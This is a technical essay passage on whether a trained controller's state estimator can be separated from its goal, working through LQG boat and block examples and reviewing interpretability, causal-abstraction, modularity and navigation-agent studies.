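The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the correct pair a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Their support for this is weaker. They cite the complexity of human biases and disagreement about what counts as rational, and they present the claim as a conjecture. It may well not apply to simple artificial agents. The boat's agent, for example, has the short description "an optimal LQG controller with V = 6 and R = 2", which is exactly as long as "an optimal LQG controller with V = 2 and R = 6".

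Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable goals and behaviour, which they use to interpret one another and could not have learned from observation alone. For the boat, one such assumption, that the agent is optimal, reduces the possible values of R from infinitely many to two.

### Does it help to look inside?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, whereas a researcher can also inspect a network's internals. The table shows that, for the boat's network without an action copy, the internals don't settle what the behaviour leaves open. Experiments on other small networks suggest that the difficulty is more general.

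Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute the function on their own, and then for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

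Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. To test each place, they ran the network on two inputs, transplanted some of the activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

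The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates. This reduction is consistent with the boat with an action copy, where only one pair of weights would work for every goal.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem here either, because preferring smaller circuits still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that large models may behave differently, but they ask for evidence that the problem disappears with size. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

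One view is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes. Both readings of the boat's controller predict every action correctly, so an engineer who only needs predictions can use either. But the two readings differ in how much weight the agent gives to effort, so this view is of little help to someone who wants to know the agent's goal.

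### Restricting the translation

The transplant test uses a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and its result depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every invertible map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm with the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each layer's activations can still produce every possible output. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, although they could not do the task at all. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that without restrictions on the map, and under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm.

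Sutter and colleagues agree that allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, avoids the trivial result, but they point out that this assumes the network stores information linearly, which is not always true. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became less complex as training progressed, so a map's complexity seems to carry some information about what the network has learnt.

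A linear map can also make a model appear to use a variable that it does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical language model with one extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable. Transplanting this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. The same thing happened with real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The researchers therefore consider passing the transplant test necessary but not sufficient.

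The boat's two readings pass the test under an even stricter rule that allows only a change of units, because the only map they need is multiplication by 1.5. If someone transplants the memory unit's activation from one voyage to another, both readings correctly predict every later action, so there are still two possible values for R. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

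### Breaking the tie

The two readings of the boat's network disagree about the sensor, and the sensor is something one can measure. For an optimal agent, the earlier equations give

V = (1/K)·(1/K − 1) and R = (1/L)·(1/L − 1).

If the sensor's noise variance is 6, K has to be 1/3. Since the overall gain is 1/6, L is then 1/2, and R is 2.

This also requires the agent to be optimal for the sensor that the researcher measured. The researcher can partly check this from the network's weights. With V = 12, for instance, K would be 1/4 and L would have to be 2/3. The memory weight would then be 1/4 instead of 1/3, so the researcher would know that something was wrong. The check fails where it matters most, if the agent trained with the poor sensor and someone later installed the good one. The researcher then measures V = 2, assumes that the agent is optimal and concludes that R is 6. This is three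 times the true value, even though every weight fits.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests a similar solution for networks in general: adding an independent account of what their internal states represent. If the boat's memory unit represents the best estimate of the boat's distance, its correct scale depends on the sensor. In the first agent's units, the best estimate is the activation itself when V is 6 and 1.5 times the activation when V is 2. Fixing the scale decides between the two readings, but one still has to choose which sensor counts, and the one used during training seems the better candidate. One can then no longer read the goal from the network alone.

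An action copy can make the two agents' networks differ even though their policies are the same in normal operation. In the separable version, the memory weight is 2/3 for the agent with the poor sensor and 1/2 for the other, and rescaling the unit doesn't change these values. An experimenter could then tell the agents apart by supplying a false copy. This works only if training has found the separable weights, which isn't guaranteed. If the network ignores the copy, we can't infer anything about R from the copy's presence in the architecture.

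## Does a modular architecture force a modular solution?

A modular architecture does not force a modular solution. Consider a block on a frictionless surface, with position p and velocity v, and a goal whose cost at each moment is p² + 2v² + u². The optimal action is u = −(p + 2v). The block is controlled by a network with two modules, labelled "estimator" and "controller". The estimator receives the sensor readings and sends a single number to the controller, which has no memory and turns that number into an action. Training can produce an optimal network in which the estimator sends its estimate of p + 2v and the controller reverses the sign.

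The wiring is modular, but the goal has determined what the first module sends. A position of 2 with a velocity of 0 and a position of 0 with a velocity of 1 both give the message 2. If the goal changes to bringing the block to rest anywhere, with cost 4v² + u², the optimal action becomes −2v, which is 0 in the first case and −2 in the second. No amount of retraining will let the second module produce both actions from the same message.

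A second module with memory could do better. The message changes at the rate v + 2u, so the module can recover the velocity v by tracking that rate and subtracting twice its own action, u. But the "controller" would then contain an estimator.

### Estimating only what the control law needs

Engineers sometimes build such first modules on purpose. A functional observer estimates only certain combinations of the state variables, which can save memory when the plant is large. Estimating only the combinations that the controller needs is often not enough, because predicting them can require other variables.

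*Time-Delay Compensators for Linear Systems with Delayed Output Measurements* (Trinh, Nam and Nguyen, 2026) designs functional observers for plants whose sensor readings arrive late. In one example, the plant has two state variables and the sensor measures only the first, with a delay of one second. The observer estimates only the second variable, because that variable's rate of change depends only on the variable itself and the action. If the controller needed the first variable instead, the observer would have to estimate both, since the first variable's rate of change depends on the second. The size of the estimator this plant needs therefore depends on the goal.

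The goal also affects how the observer uses its action copy. In the design by Trinh and colleagues, the weight on the current action equals that action's effect on the estimated combination. For the block, this weight is 2 if the observer estimates p + 2v and 0 if it estimates p alone. In the boat example, the state was a single number, so an action copy could keep the goal out of the estimator's weights. It can't do that here if the estimator tracks only what the goal requires.

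*A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (Fernando, 2026) shows how small such an observer can be. Suppose an unknown constant force pushes the block, and the block's temperature has no effect on its motion. The sensor measures only the position, and the controller needs only the velocity. The observer must also estimate the force, because the force changes the velocity, but it can leave out the temperature. It therefore estimates two of the three unmeasured variables, although the controller needs only one. This works even though position data could never reveal the temperature.

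These results assume noise-free readings. With noise, estimating only p + 2v often saves less, because the best estimate of p + 2v is the best estimate of p plus twice the best estimate of v, and the filter that updates it generally has to hold both. The first module may then contain the whole state and compress only the message it sends to the second. A researcher could find the velocity inside the first module and still be unable to change the goal by retraining the second.

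### Do modules specialize by themselves?

A boundary in the wiring might encourage a division of labour even if it doesn't force one. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this with a network of two recurrent modules, each receiving an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Ideally, each module would recognize its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

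Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activations. They silenced a module and measured how much worse a joint readout became at identifying each digit. They also held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activations remained. A fully specialized module would score highly for one digit and no better than the baseline for the other.

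With 25 units in each module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction. Specialization was still weak when fewer than about 70 of these were present, even though the standard index of modularity was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equal modules. Specialization rose sharply only when very few connections remained. An earlier study with 100 units per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), found that two of its three measures began to rise only when less than 1 per cent of the possible connections were present. That still allows up to 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message.

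The 2025 experiments also varied the environment. The modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because recognizing one digit then helped predict the other, and more when each module received letters from a different part of the alphabet. Scarce resources also increased specialization. The number of connections between the modules mattered most when each module saw only its own digit. When both modules saw both digits, their size mattered most, and they divided the work once a single module was too small to recognize both digits.

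In one version of the network, each module had its own output and the more confident module decided. Often one module made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. This counted as weak specialization under Béna and Goodman's measures because the deciding module could identify both digits, but they acknowledge that it is arguably specialization of another kind. That kind is the most similar to the split between an estimator and a controller, so their measures may underestimate such a split.

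Specialization also changed over time, dropping as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. It then levelled off when the images were fixed, but kept falling when fresh noise affected them at every step. A controller that steers by noisy readings resembles the second case, because continued exchange of information between its modules is useful. This is only an analogy, because the network classified digits and its outputs did not affect its later inputs.

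In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation of why modules learn more than their intended share. They study linear networks whose inputs combine features that many examples share, such as size, shape and colour, with a tag that is unique to each example. Three features with two values each give eight examples. Some of the outputs depend only on the shared features. A module that used only these features could learn those outputs from four random examples 91 per cent of the time, whereas one that also relied on the tags would have to see all eight.

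Gradient descent first learns the strongest pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, which involves both the features and the tags. An undivided network therefore always uses the tags to some extent, even for outputs that the shared features fully determine. Giving these outputs their own module doesn't help if the module still receives the tags. Only separating both inputs and outputs works. Jarvis and colleagues use a strict criterion, counting any influence of the tags as a failure, however small.

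They also tested a nonlinear network on images of three-digit numbers. It had separate outputs for the individual digits and for the full number. When the two tasks shared their layers, learning the full numbers interfered with recognizing the digits. With separate layers, the error for individual digits was close to zero, including on new images.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a module specializes only if the correlation it should learn is the only consistent one in its data. For example, a module meant to detect the colour red will also learn to detect the Ferrari logo if many red objects in its images carry one. The block's first module is in a similar position when it trains under a single goal. The error signal that reaches it through the second module concerns only p + 2v, so training does not reward it for reporting position and velocity separately.

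### Putting a label on the message

A designer might try to solve this by prescribing what the first module outputs. Concept-bottleneck models do this in image classification. The first part of the network has to output named features, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and the second part has to predict the species from these outputs alone. Researchers call it leakage when the outputs contain information beyond the named features.

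The block shows how leakage can arise. Suppose the message should be the position, and the second module reverses its sign. The first module trains on two errors, the squared difference between the message and the true position and the squared difference between the action and the optimal action. If the message is p + a·v, the first error is a²·v² and the second is (2 − a)²·v². With equal weights, their sum is smallest at a = 1, so the output labelled "position" equals position plus velocity. Giving the second error a tenth of the weight lowers a to about 0.18, but the message still includes some velocity.

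Training the first module on the position alone removes the leak, since a is then 0. But an accurate label is useful only if the message contains everything the control law needs, and the position alone isn't enough for the second module to stop the block. An action of −p on a frictionless surface works like a spring, so the block swings back and forth around the target.

In classifiers, even training the parts separately may not force a modular solution. The first part usually outputs a confidence level, and its confidence that a wing is red, whether 60 or 90 per cent, can depend on other details of the image. The second part can then use the information about those details. Rounding the outputs to yes or no limits this but also discards real uncertainty about the wing.

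### Language models in an engineered runtime

Agents based on language models also have a visible boundary. Each agent combines a language model, which is a network trained to predict text, with a runtime, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between them after Descartes' division of mind and body. The runtime puts the user's goal, as text, into a prompt with descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model writes its next request, and the runtime executes it and adds the result to the next prompt.

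This boundary separates the model from rules that developers keep in the runtime, including permissions, retry limits, stopping criteria and the format of the agent's stored memory. Developers can change these rules without retraining the model. They can also record everything that passes between the model and the runtime, or block some of it.

The goal enters the model along with the observations, and the same network works out both what the situation is and what to do about it, so the boundary doesn't separate a world model from a goal. In the boat's network with a variable target, the target likewise reached the memory unit as well as the output. Changing the text can change what the agent pursues, but that doesn't show whether the model processes the goal separately from its knowledge of the world. How the model responds to the text also depends on its weights, which the runtime doesn't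 control.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls training "orthogonal to the cut". The boundary exists as long as the rules stay in the runtime, whether the model learnt by predicting text, by reinforcement learning (in which rewards for good outcomes adjust the weights) or by both. The paper also argues that the division of labour can shift without removing the boundary. When developers train a model on the outcomes of its tool use, the model can learn which tools to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors, so the rules in the runtime decide less. This seems plausible, but the paper's analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much control has moved.

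### What does enforce a split?

Wiring determines which signals a module can send and receive. To keep the goal out of the estimator, a designer also has to control what the estimator learns from. One way is to train the estimator only to predict the next reading, freeze its weights, and then train the control law on the cost. The estimator then never receives an error signal that depends on the goal.

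The estimator can still come to depend on the goal through its training data. Suppose the boat's network has an action copy, but every training voyage used the same control gain L. If both gains are 1/2, the weights m = 1/4 and d = 0 ignore the copy and still predict the next reading as well as the separable pair does. An estimator frozen with these weights will make worse predictions as soon as L changes.

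Small random actions solve this problem because they move the boat and appear in the copy but are not determined by the activation. For the boat, they raise the cost per step by (R + P) times their variance. When R = V = 2, random actions with a variance of 0.1 raise it from 3 to 3.4. This increase lasts only while the designer is collecting the data.

Freezing a fully trained estimator does not worsen control if the separation principle applies and the estimator has room for the whole state. If it has less room, training it on prediction can make it track the wrong variables. Suppose the boat's sensors also report the height of the waves, which drifts in the same way as the boat's distance but with movements and sensor errors ten times as large. An estimator with one memory unit predicts the readings best by using the unit almost entirely for the waves. A control law that received only this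 unit's value could not steer the boat. If it also received the latest distance reading, the best it could do would be about 3.09 per step instead of 3. The difference is small because the boat is easy to steer without memory, but it could be far larger for a plant like the block, where the controller has to infer velocity from a series of readings.

Another method is to vary the goal during training and supply it only to the control law. For the block, suppose some goals require the action −(p + 2v) and others require −2v. The first module doesn't receive the goal, so its message must let the second module compute either action. This takes two numbers that together determine p and v, although each number can be a mixture of p and v. Varying the goal doesn't help if every goal needs the same combination. If the goals require −(p + 2v) and −2·(p + 2v), for instance, the first module can still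 send p + 2v alone.

An estimator that doesn't know the goal needs the action copy, but training may only slightly favor using the copy properly. For example, suppose the boat's network has no copy and its memory weight is fixed at 1/3, which is right for R = 6. If R changes to 2 and only the output weight adapts, the cost is about 3.01 per step instead of 3. A designer who relies on varied goals may therefore need a wide range of them, or a plant in which wrong predictions raise the cost more.

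A nonlinear estimator could also infer the goal from the copy, because dividing the last action by the last estimate gives −L. This would not help in the boat example, but it might help a small estimator for a large plant, which could then track only the variables that the goal requires.

The channel between the modules needs different limits in each direction. From the estimator to the control law, it must be able to carry the whole state, or the estimator may send only a combination such as p + 2v. In the other direction, it should carry only the action. Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest that this second limit has to be strict, since modules with moderately sparse connections specialized poorly. They also found that accuracy rose as they allowed more connections, so isolating modules can reduce performance.

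In *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Wigren (2023) use a recurrent network as the observer. It receives the last readings, the last action and its own last estimate, but not the target. A second network, which has no memory, turns the estimate into an action. The estimate also serves as the observer's memory, so it cannot be reduced to the one combination of variables that the control law needs if predicting that combination requires other variables.

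They trained this structure by reinforcement learning on a randomly generated linear plant with ten state variables and compared it with an undivided recurrent network. The structured network learnt much faster, and after 800,000 steps it followed its targets more accurately. On a simulated pair of water tanks, a version with an additional recurrent network for measured disturbances alone performed best. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the split, because the structured networks also had a much smaller state (10 numbers instead of 64 for the linear plant, and 3 instead of 64 for the tanks).

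Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the trained networks contained the linear plant's state. Linear combinations of the activations closely matched the true state variables in both the structured and the undivided network, so the split was not necessary for learning a state estimate. The check may also be easier to pass than it looks, because the data came from runs at 100 target levels, and once a linear plant settles at a level, all of its state variables are roughly proportional to that level. Testing for separation would require changing the reward and seeing whether the same observer still worked.

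Zhang and colleagues trained the observer and the control law together, so the reward could shape the observer's weights too. They chose joint training because the separation principle does not generally hold for nonlinear plants, where the best observer may depend on the control law.

Gradient routing can prevent such an influence while still training both parts at once. The network computes actions as usual, but during training the designer blocks certain error signals from changing certain weights. For the boat, the prediction error would change only the estimator's weights, and the cost would change only the output weight. Duan and colleagues found that without such a restriction, the gradient for each gain depends on the other gain. With routing, the estimator no longer adapts to the control law's mistakes, and unlike a frozen estimator, it can keep learning from the new situations an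 improving controller creates. It still needs varied actions, for the same reason a frozen estimator does.

In an LQG problem, routing need not worsen the final policy, because the best estimator is the same for every goal. If the problem is nonlinear or the estimator is too small, performance may suffer, because routing prevents the adaptation that Zhang and colleagues wanted to allow. Even with routing, a control law with memory and access to the readings could develop its own estimator. The network would then have two estimators, and the control law might rely mainly on its own, the only one trained on the cost.

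## What has been found inside trained agents?

Researchers have found estimates of the world's state in many trained networks, plans that influence behaviour in a game-playing agent, and units specialized for different strategies in agents that navigate a grid. They did not show, in any of the cases below, that an agent's estimator could stay the same while its goal changed.

Information in a network is decodable if a researcher can calculate it from the activations, usually with a probe, which is a linear formula fitted to examples. The network uses the information if changing the activations that carry it changes the actions as expected. Neither result shows that the network has separate parts for estimation and control. In the boat's network without an action copy, the activation of the memory unit equals the estimate and determines the action, so a researcher would find the estimate both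 decodable and in use, but the unit's memory weight still depends on the goal.

### Steering to a remembered target

The closest direct comparison of undivided and modular controllers comes from neuroscience. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents on a virtual task that macaques had also learnt. A target appears on the ground 1 to 4 metres away and disappears after 0.3 seconds. The agent steers with a simulated joystick and earns a reward if it stops within 65 cm of the target. There are no stable landmarks, so it has to track its position using a noisy reading of its speed and a copy of its last joystick command.

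Each agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to train the actor. After training, only the actor steers. The holistic actor was a single recurrent network of 220 units. The modular actor was a recurrent network of 128 units followed by a network without memory, with a similar total number of weights. The critic came in the same two versions, except that only the second module of the modular critic received the current action, so the first could not accurately compute that action's value. The researchers trained all four combinations of actor and critic, each from eight random starting points.

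The modular actor must form its position estimate in the first module, because the second cannot accumulate readings over time. However, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki point out that this doesn't confine the choice of action to the second module. Since both modules are trained together, the first may already compute part of the action. The block in the previous section had the same problem, because its "estimator" sent only p + 2v.

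All four types learnt to reach the targets, and linear probes could recover the task's variables from their activations. They differed in how they weighed their two sources of information. During training, the difference between commanded and actual speed had a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the maximum speed, and the error in the speed reading had one of 10 per cent. The actual speed depends only on the latest command and fresh noise, so the best estimator gain for speed is constant:

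K = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

An optimal agent therefore bases 80 per cent of its speed estimate on the reading and 20 per cent on the command. If the two noise levels were swapped, K would be 0.2.

No single weight in a network of this size has to equal K, so the researchers inferred the weighting from behaviour. They built reference agents with an extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear plants, and fixed its gain at the value for one noise pattern or the other. They then increased both kinds of noise during testing, in 25 combinations. A controller's performance drops most with noisier speed readings if it relies on those readings, or with less predictable movements if it relies on its commands.

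The fully modular agent's pattern of errors was closest to that of the filter with the correct gain. Agents with holistic critics were more like the filter with the wrong gain, which gave too much weight to the less reliable source. They needed much longer training, or a larger difference between the two noise levels, to correct this.

### Changing the plant without changing the goal

The weighting also affected how well the agents coped with new conditions. In one test, the researchers froze the agents' weights and increased the joystick gain, so the same command moved the agent 1.5 or 2 times as fast. The joystick gain is part of the plant and is unrelated to K and L.

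At twice the usual speed, the command copy indicates only half the true speed. Ignoring noise, an estimator with K = 0.8 then gives 0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.9 of the true speed, and one with K = 0.2 gives 0.6. If agents using these estimators head straight for a target 4 metres away, the first stops 44 cm too far, still inside the reward zone, and the second stops about 2.7 metres too far. The trained agents differed in the same direction, with modular critics leading to smaller errors than holistic critics. The fully modular agents made the smallest errors, comparable to the monkeys'.

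In a second test, a one-second push moved the agent off course, peaking at up to 200 cm/s forwards or backwards and turning it at up to 120 degrees per second. The agents with modular critics again coped better. Across the four types, the correlation between the forward push and the error in the decoded stopping distance ranged from −0.69 to −0.30, and it was weaker in the agents with modular critics.

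In both tests, agents that steered poorly also had less accurate position estimates, as measured by the probes, but this is only a correlation. In the joystick test, the researchers also fitted a new probe for each joystick gain, so the probes may understate the errors in some estimates. If an agent's estimate were always 60 per cent of the true distance, for example, a new probe would scale it up and show no error, but the agent would still overshoot.

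### How much did the modular actor contribute?

Much of the advantage came from the critic, which is not used for steering after training, so these results do not clearly show that agents do better when estimation and control are separate.

To separate the effects of poor estimates from those of poor control, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki replaced one actor's recurrent network with an extended Kalman filter and trained the actor with a holistic critic. The agent still took less efficient paths and earned less reward per second than the fully modular agent, because the holistic critic had taught it a worse way to use its estimates. The researchers add that making the actor modular may not help when the critic gives a training signal this poor.

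They then trained agents with five types of critic and three types of actor for much longer. One critic had the same two modules as the modular critic, but both received the current action, and it did no better than the undivided critic. The modular critic's advantage therefore came from withholding the action from its first module, which supports the previous section's argument that it matters which signals a module can receive.

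The modular agent's advantage also depended on the tests. The faster joystick and the pushes both make the command copy misleading, so they favour agents that rely on their speed readings. The researchers trained modular and holistic agents under 16 combinations of noise levels and found that those relying more on the readings did better on both tests. When they instead made the readings much noisier than the movements, the holistic agent's overreliance on its commands helped it outperform the modular agent. The modular agent had learnt the noise levels of its training task more accurately, which helps only if the new task has similar noise levels.

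The published tests changed the plant and the noise but not the reward, so they show how good the estimates are without showing whether they depend on the goal. One could test whether the modular actor was separable by freezing its recurrent module, adding a penalty for using the joystick, and retraining only the second module. If this produced the best policy for the new reward, the recurrent module would have been a reusable estimator, at least for that change.

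Even the reference agents did not keep the target apart from the state. Their filter tracked the agent's position relative to the target, to save two variables. The boat's controller did the same by subtracting the target from each reading. This estimate works well for steering, but no number in it represents the agent's position alone.

### State estimates without special modules

Networks can also form state estimates when no part of their architecture is dedicated to estimation. Often a single best guess is not enough, and the estimate has to be a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far.

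*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looked for belief states in language models that read sequences from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between states an observer can't see and produce a visible symbol at each step. Linear probes could recover the belief states from the language models' activations. The study compared these probes with ones fitted to shuffled belief states, and checked whether the activations reflected the particular process that produced the sequence. For most processes, the belief states were easier to decode when the models read the original sequences than when they read sequences that preserved only short-range correlations. The activations therefore seem to contain more than a summary of the last few symbols.

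These models predicted symbols and had no plant to control. They show that something like an estimator can arise from reading a sequence, but not whether a controller would interfere with it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did examine agents that act. They move around a grid with 39 walkable squares, where they may hold a key and a door may be open or closed. The study tried to decode this information before and after the model's reasoning, the text it produces before it acts:

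| Probe's answer for the agent's position | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right (chance: 2.56%) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| At most one step away | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| At most two steps away | 99.0% | 83.5% |

Whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open were easier to decode, but here too the probes did better before the reasoning than after it. The model may still hold the position in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may have kept only what the next action requires, so the drop in decodability doesn't show that the model first estimates the state and then passes it to a controller. A researcher who probed only after the reasoning would underestimate the information available before it.

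There are also mathematical reasons to expect belief states in fairly simple networks. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a linear memory can exactly track the logarithms of the belief state's probabilities when the hidden state changes deterministically. It also constructs memories for nearly deterministic changes, with one memory unit for each possible state. These results show that a suitable memory exists, but training might find a different one.

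### Networks trained on linear plants

An LQG problem would be the ideal test, because the optimal gains K and L are known exactly. One could train an undivided network on it, change the cost function, and see which weights had to change. None of the studies discussed here did this.

Some researchers instead build the split between estimator and controller into the learner, as Zhang, Mattson and Wigren did with their recurrent observer and separate feedback network. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) defines a policy as a function that computes a state representation, followed by a feedback gain applied to that representation. *Neural network learning of optimal Kalman prediction and control* (2008) derives a neural circuit from the equations for Kalman estimation and control. These systems contain estimators by design, so they are not evidence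 that ordinary training would produce one.

In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) study a problem close to LQG but without the noise. They trained a recurrent network of 100 units, given only the position of a block on a frictionless surface, to bring the block to rest at a target in discrete time. With exact readings there is no Kalman gain to find, because two successive positions and the action between them determine the velocity. The network still has to learn to use this information.

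The network learnt in three stages. At first it only applied a force opposing the block's position, which in discrete time makes the block swing back and forth ever more widely. In Ger and Barak's simplified linear model, the eigenvalues of the network and plant together are 1 ± √σ at this stage, where σ measures how well the input and output weights align. If σ is −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i and the swings grow by about 2 per cent per step.

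Performance then plateaued while the recurrent weights changed, until the network could infer the velocity and the swings began to die away. The output weights could grow only after this, and their growth made the block's movements fast and smooth. The network was learning to control the block throughout, including in the second stage, which Ger and Barak call "building a world model". It developed an estimate of the velocity because better control required one.

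They also trained an identical network to imitate a finished controller's responses to random inputs. This network eventually reached the same solution, but partway through training it became much worse at controlling the block. The final behaviour is therefore not enough to work out how a network learnt it.

The evidence for a velocity estimate comes from the network's behaviour and from the eigenvalues of the combined network and plant. Ger and Barak fitted the actions with the formula −k₁·position − k₂·velocity and tracked both coefficients during training. The fit shows that the actions came to depend on velocity, but it doesn't locate an estimator. As Alazard's method showed, the same eigenvalues can often be divided between estimator and control law in several ways.

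### Does the memory hold a state or a value?

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) argues that a controller's memory, usually assumed to represent the state, could instead represent how the expected future cost would change if the state changed slightly. Control theorists call this quantity the co-state. It depends on both the state and the goal.

In an LQG problem, the co-state is the state estimate multiplied by a matrix that corresponds to P in the boat example. The boat's memory unit could therefore hold 2·x̂ when R = 2 and 3·x̂ when R = 6. With V = 2, the weights of the network without an action copy would be:

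| | R = 2 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory weight | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Input weight (P·K) | 1 | 3/2 |
| Output weight (−L/P) | −1/4 | −1/9 |

The policy under each goal is unchanged, but all three weights now depend on R. A linear probe can't show whether the unit holds the estimate or the co-state, because each is a multiple of the other.

To distinguish a representation of the co-state from one of the state, Leeftink and colleagues used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a nonlinear plant with two state variables. The agents received only partial readings of its voltage and had to bring the system to rest. A linear function of the exact state predicts the optimal co-state with a score of only about 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A higher score from a network's activations would suggest that they contain more than a linear copy of the state.

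The researchers trained six types of recurrent network from ten random starting points each. With ordinary reward training, only one type clearly exceeded the limit, at 0.909, and another reached just 0.727. They then added a training signal that rewarded the memory for matching the critic's estimate of how value changes with the observations. This raised five of the six types clearly above the limit. One of the five was the GRU, a common recurrent network with gates that control its memory. It rose from 0.870 to 0.950, and its score for the state itself rose from 0.929 to 0.985.

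Training for control thus did not usually make the co-state more decodable than a linear representation of the state would allow. Where it did, the interpretation is uncertain, because a nonlinear representation of the state could also exceed that limit. The scores measure what can be decoded from the activations, not whether the agents used the co-state to choose their actions.

### Plans and strategies

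Interventions give stronger evidence about use. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers did not give it a model of how its moves change the board.

Bush and colleagues used probes to find concepts relevant to planning and then followed how plans formed in the activations. They intervened on these plans and confirmed that they affected the agent's actions. The planning process resembled a parallel search that works from both ends of a path at once. It emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

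The agent therefore uses an internal plan, but a plan is neither a state estimate nor a goal. A box's planned route depends on both where the box is and where it should go. Changing the route can change the next moves without changing what counts as a solved puzzle. The agent also sees the whole Sokoban board, so it doesn't need a Kalman-like filter to infer the puzzle's current state.

Training can also produce specialized parts that divide the work differently from an estimator and a control law. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) studied how people and networks find their way in unfamiliar grids. Each of the 64 squares contained an object or an obstacle, and the layout changed on every trial. People first saw a map showing the goal and some landmarks. They then moved one square at a time, choosing either a direction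 or the picture of a neighbouring object. Both options led to the same adjacent squares, but the choice between them indicated the person's strategy.

In the first experiment, when people could choose freely, they chose directions for about 74 per cent of their steps in open grids and 64 per cent in grids with obstacles. They chose pictures more often near landmarks and goals. Networks trained by reinforcement learning on an equivalent task developed almost the same mixture of strategies, as well as units specialized for one strategy or the other.

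Both strategies combine knowledge with a goal, although the division between them looks like the kind one would hope to find. Choosing a direction requires an idea of where the goal lies relative to the agent, and choosing a picture requires knowing which neighbouring square leads towards it. A researcher who found two specialized groups of units could easily mislabel one as the world model and the other as the goal.

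### When does a network keep two variables apart?

Béna and Goodman found that scarce connections encourage modules to specialize. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that whether single units specialize depends partly on which combinations of values occur in the data.

Their theory considers a layer of units that must represent several variables so that a linear formula can recover them exactly. The activations cannot be negative, like the firing rates of nerve cells. The best code that meets these conditions has the smallest sum of squared activations and squared weights. A code is modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

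Suppose the variables are the positions of a boat and its target, each −1 (left), 0 (middle) or 1 (right). A modular code could use one unit for the boat's position plus 1 and another for the target's position plus 1. A mixed code could use one unit for the sum of the two positions and another for their difference, adding a constant c to each and dividing the result by √2. The constant has to be just large enough to prevent negative activations. The two codes have equally large weights, so only their activations matter in comparing them.

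| Equally frequent combinations | c | Energy of modular code | Energy of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at an extreme, in all four ways | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One at an extreme, the other in the middle | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, the boat and target can both be at −1, so their sum can be −2 and the mixed unit needs a large constant, which uses a lot of energy. In the second case, the sum never falls below −1, so a smaller constant is enough and mixing saves energy. The two variables are uncorrelated in both cases, so correlation alone can't explain the difference.

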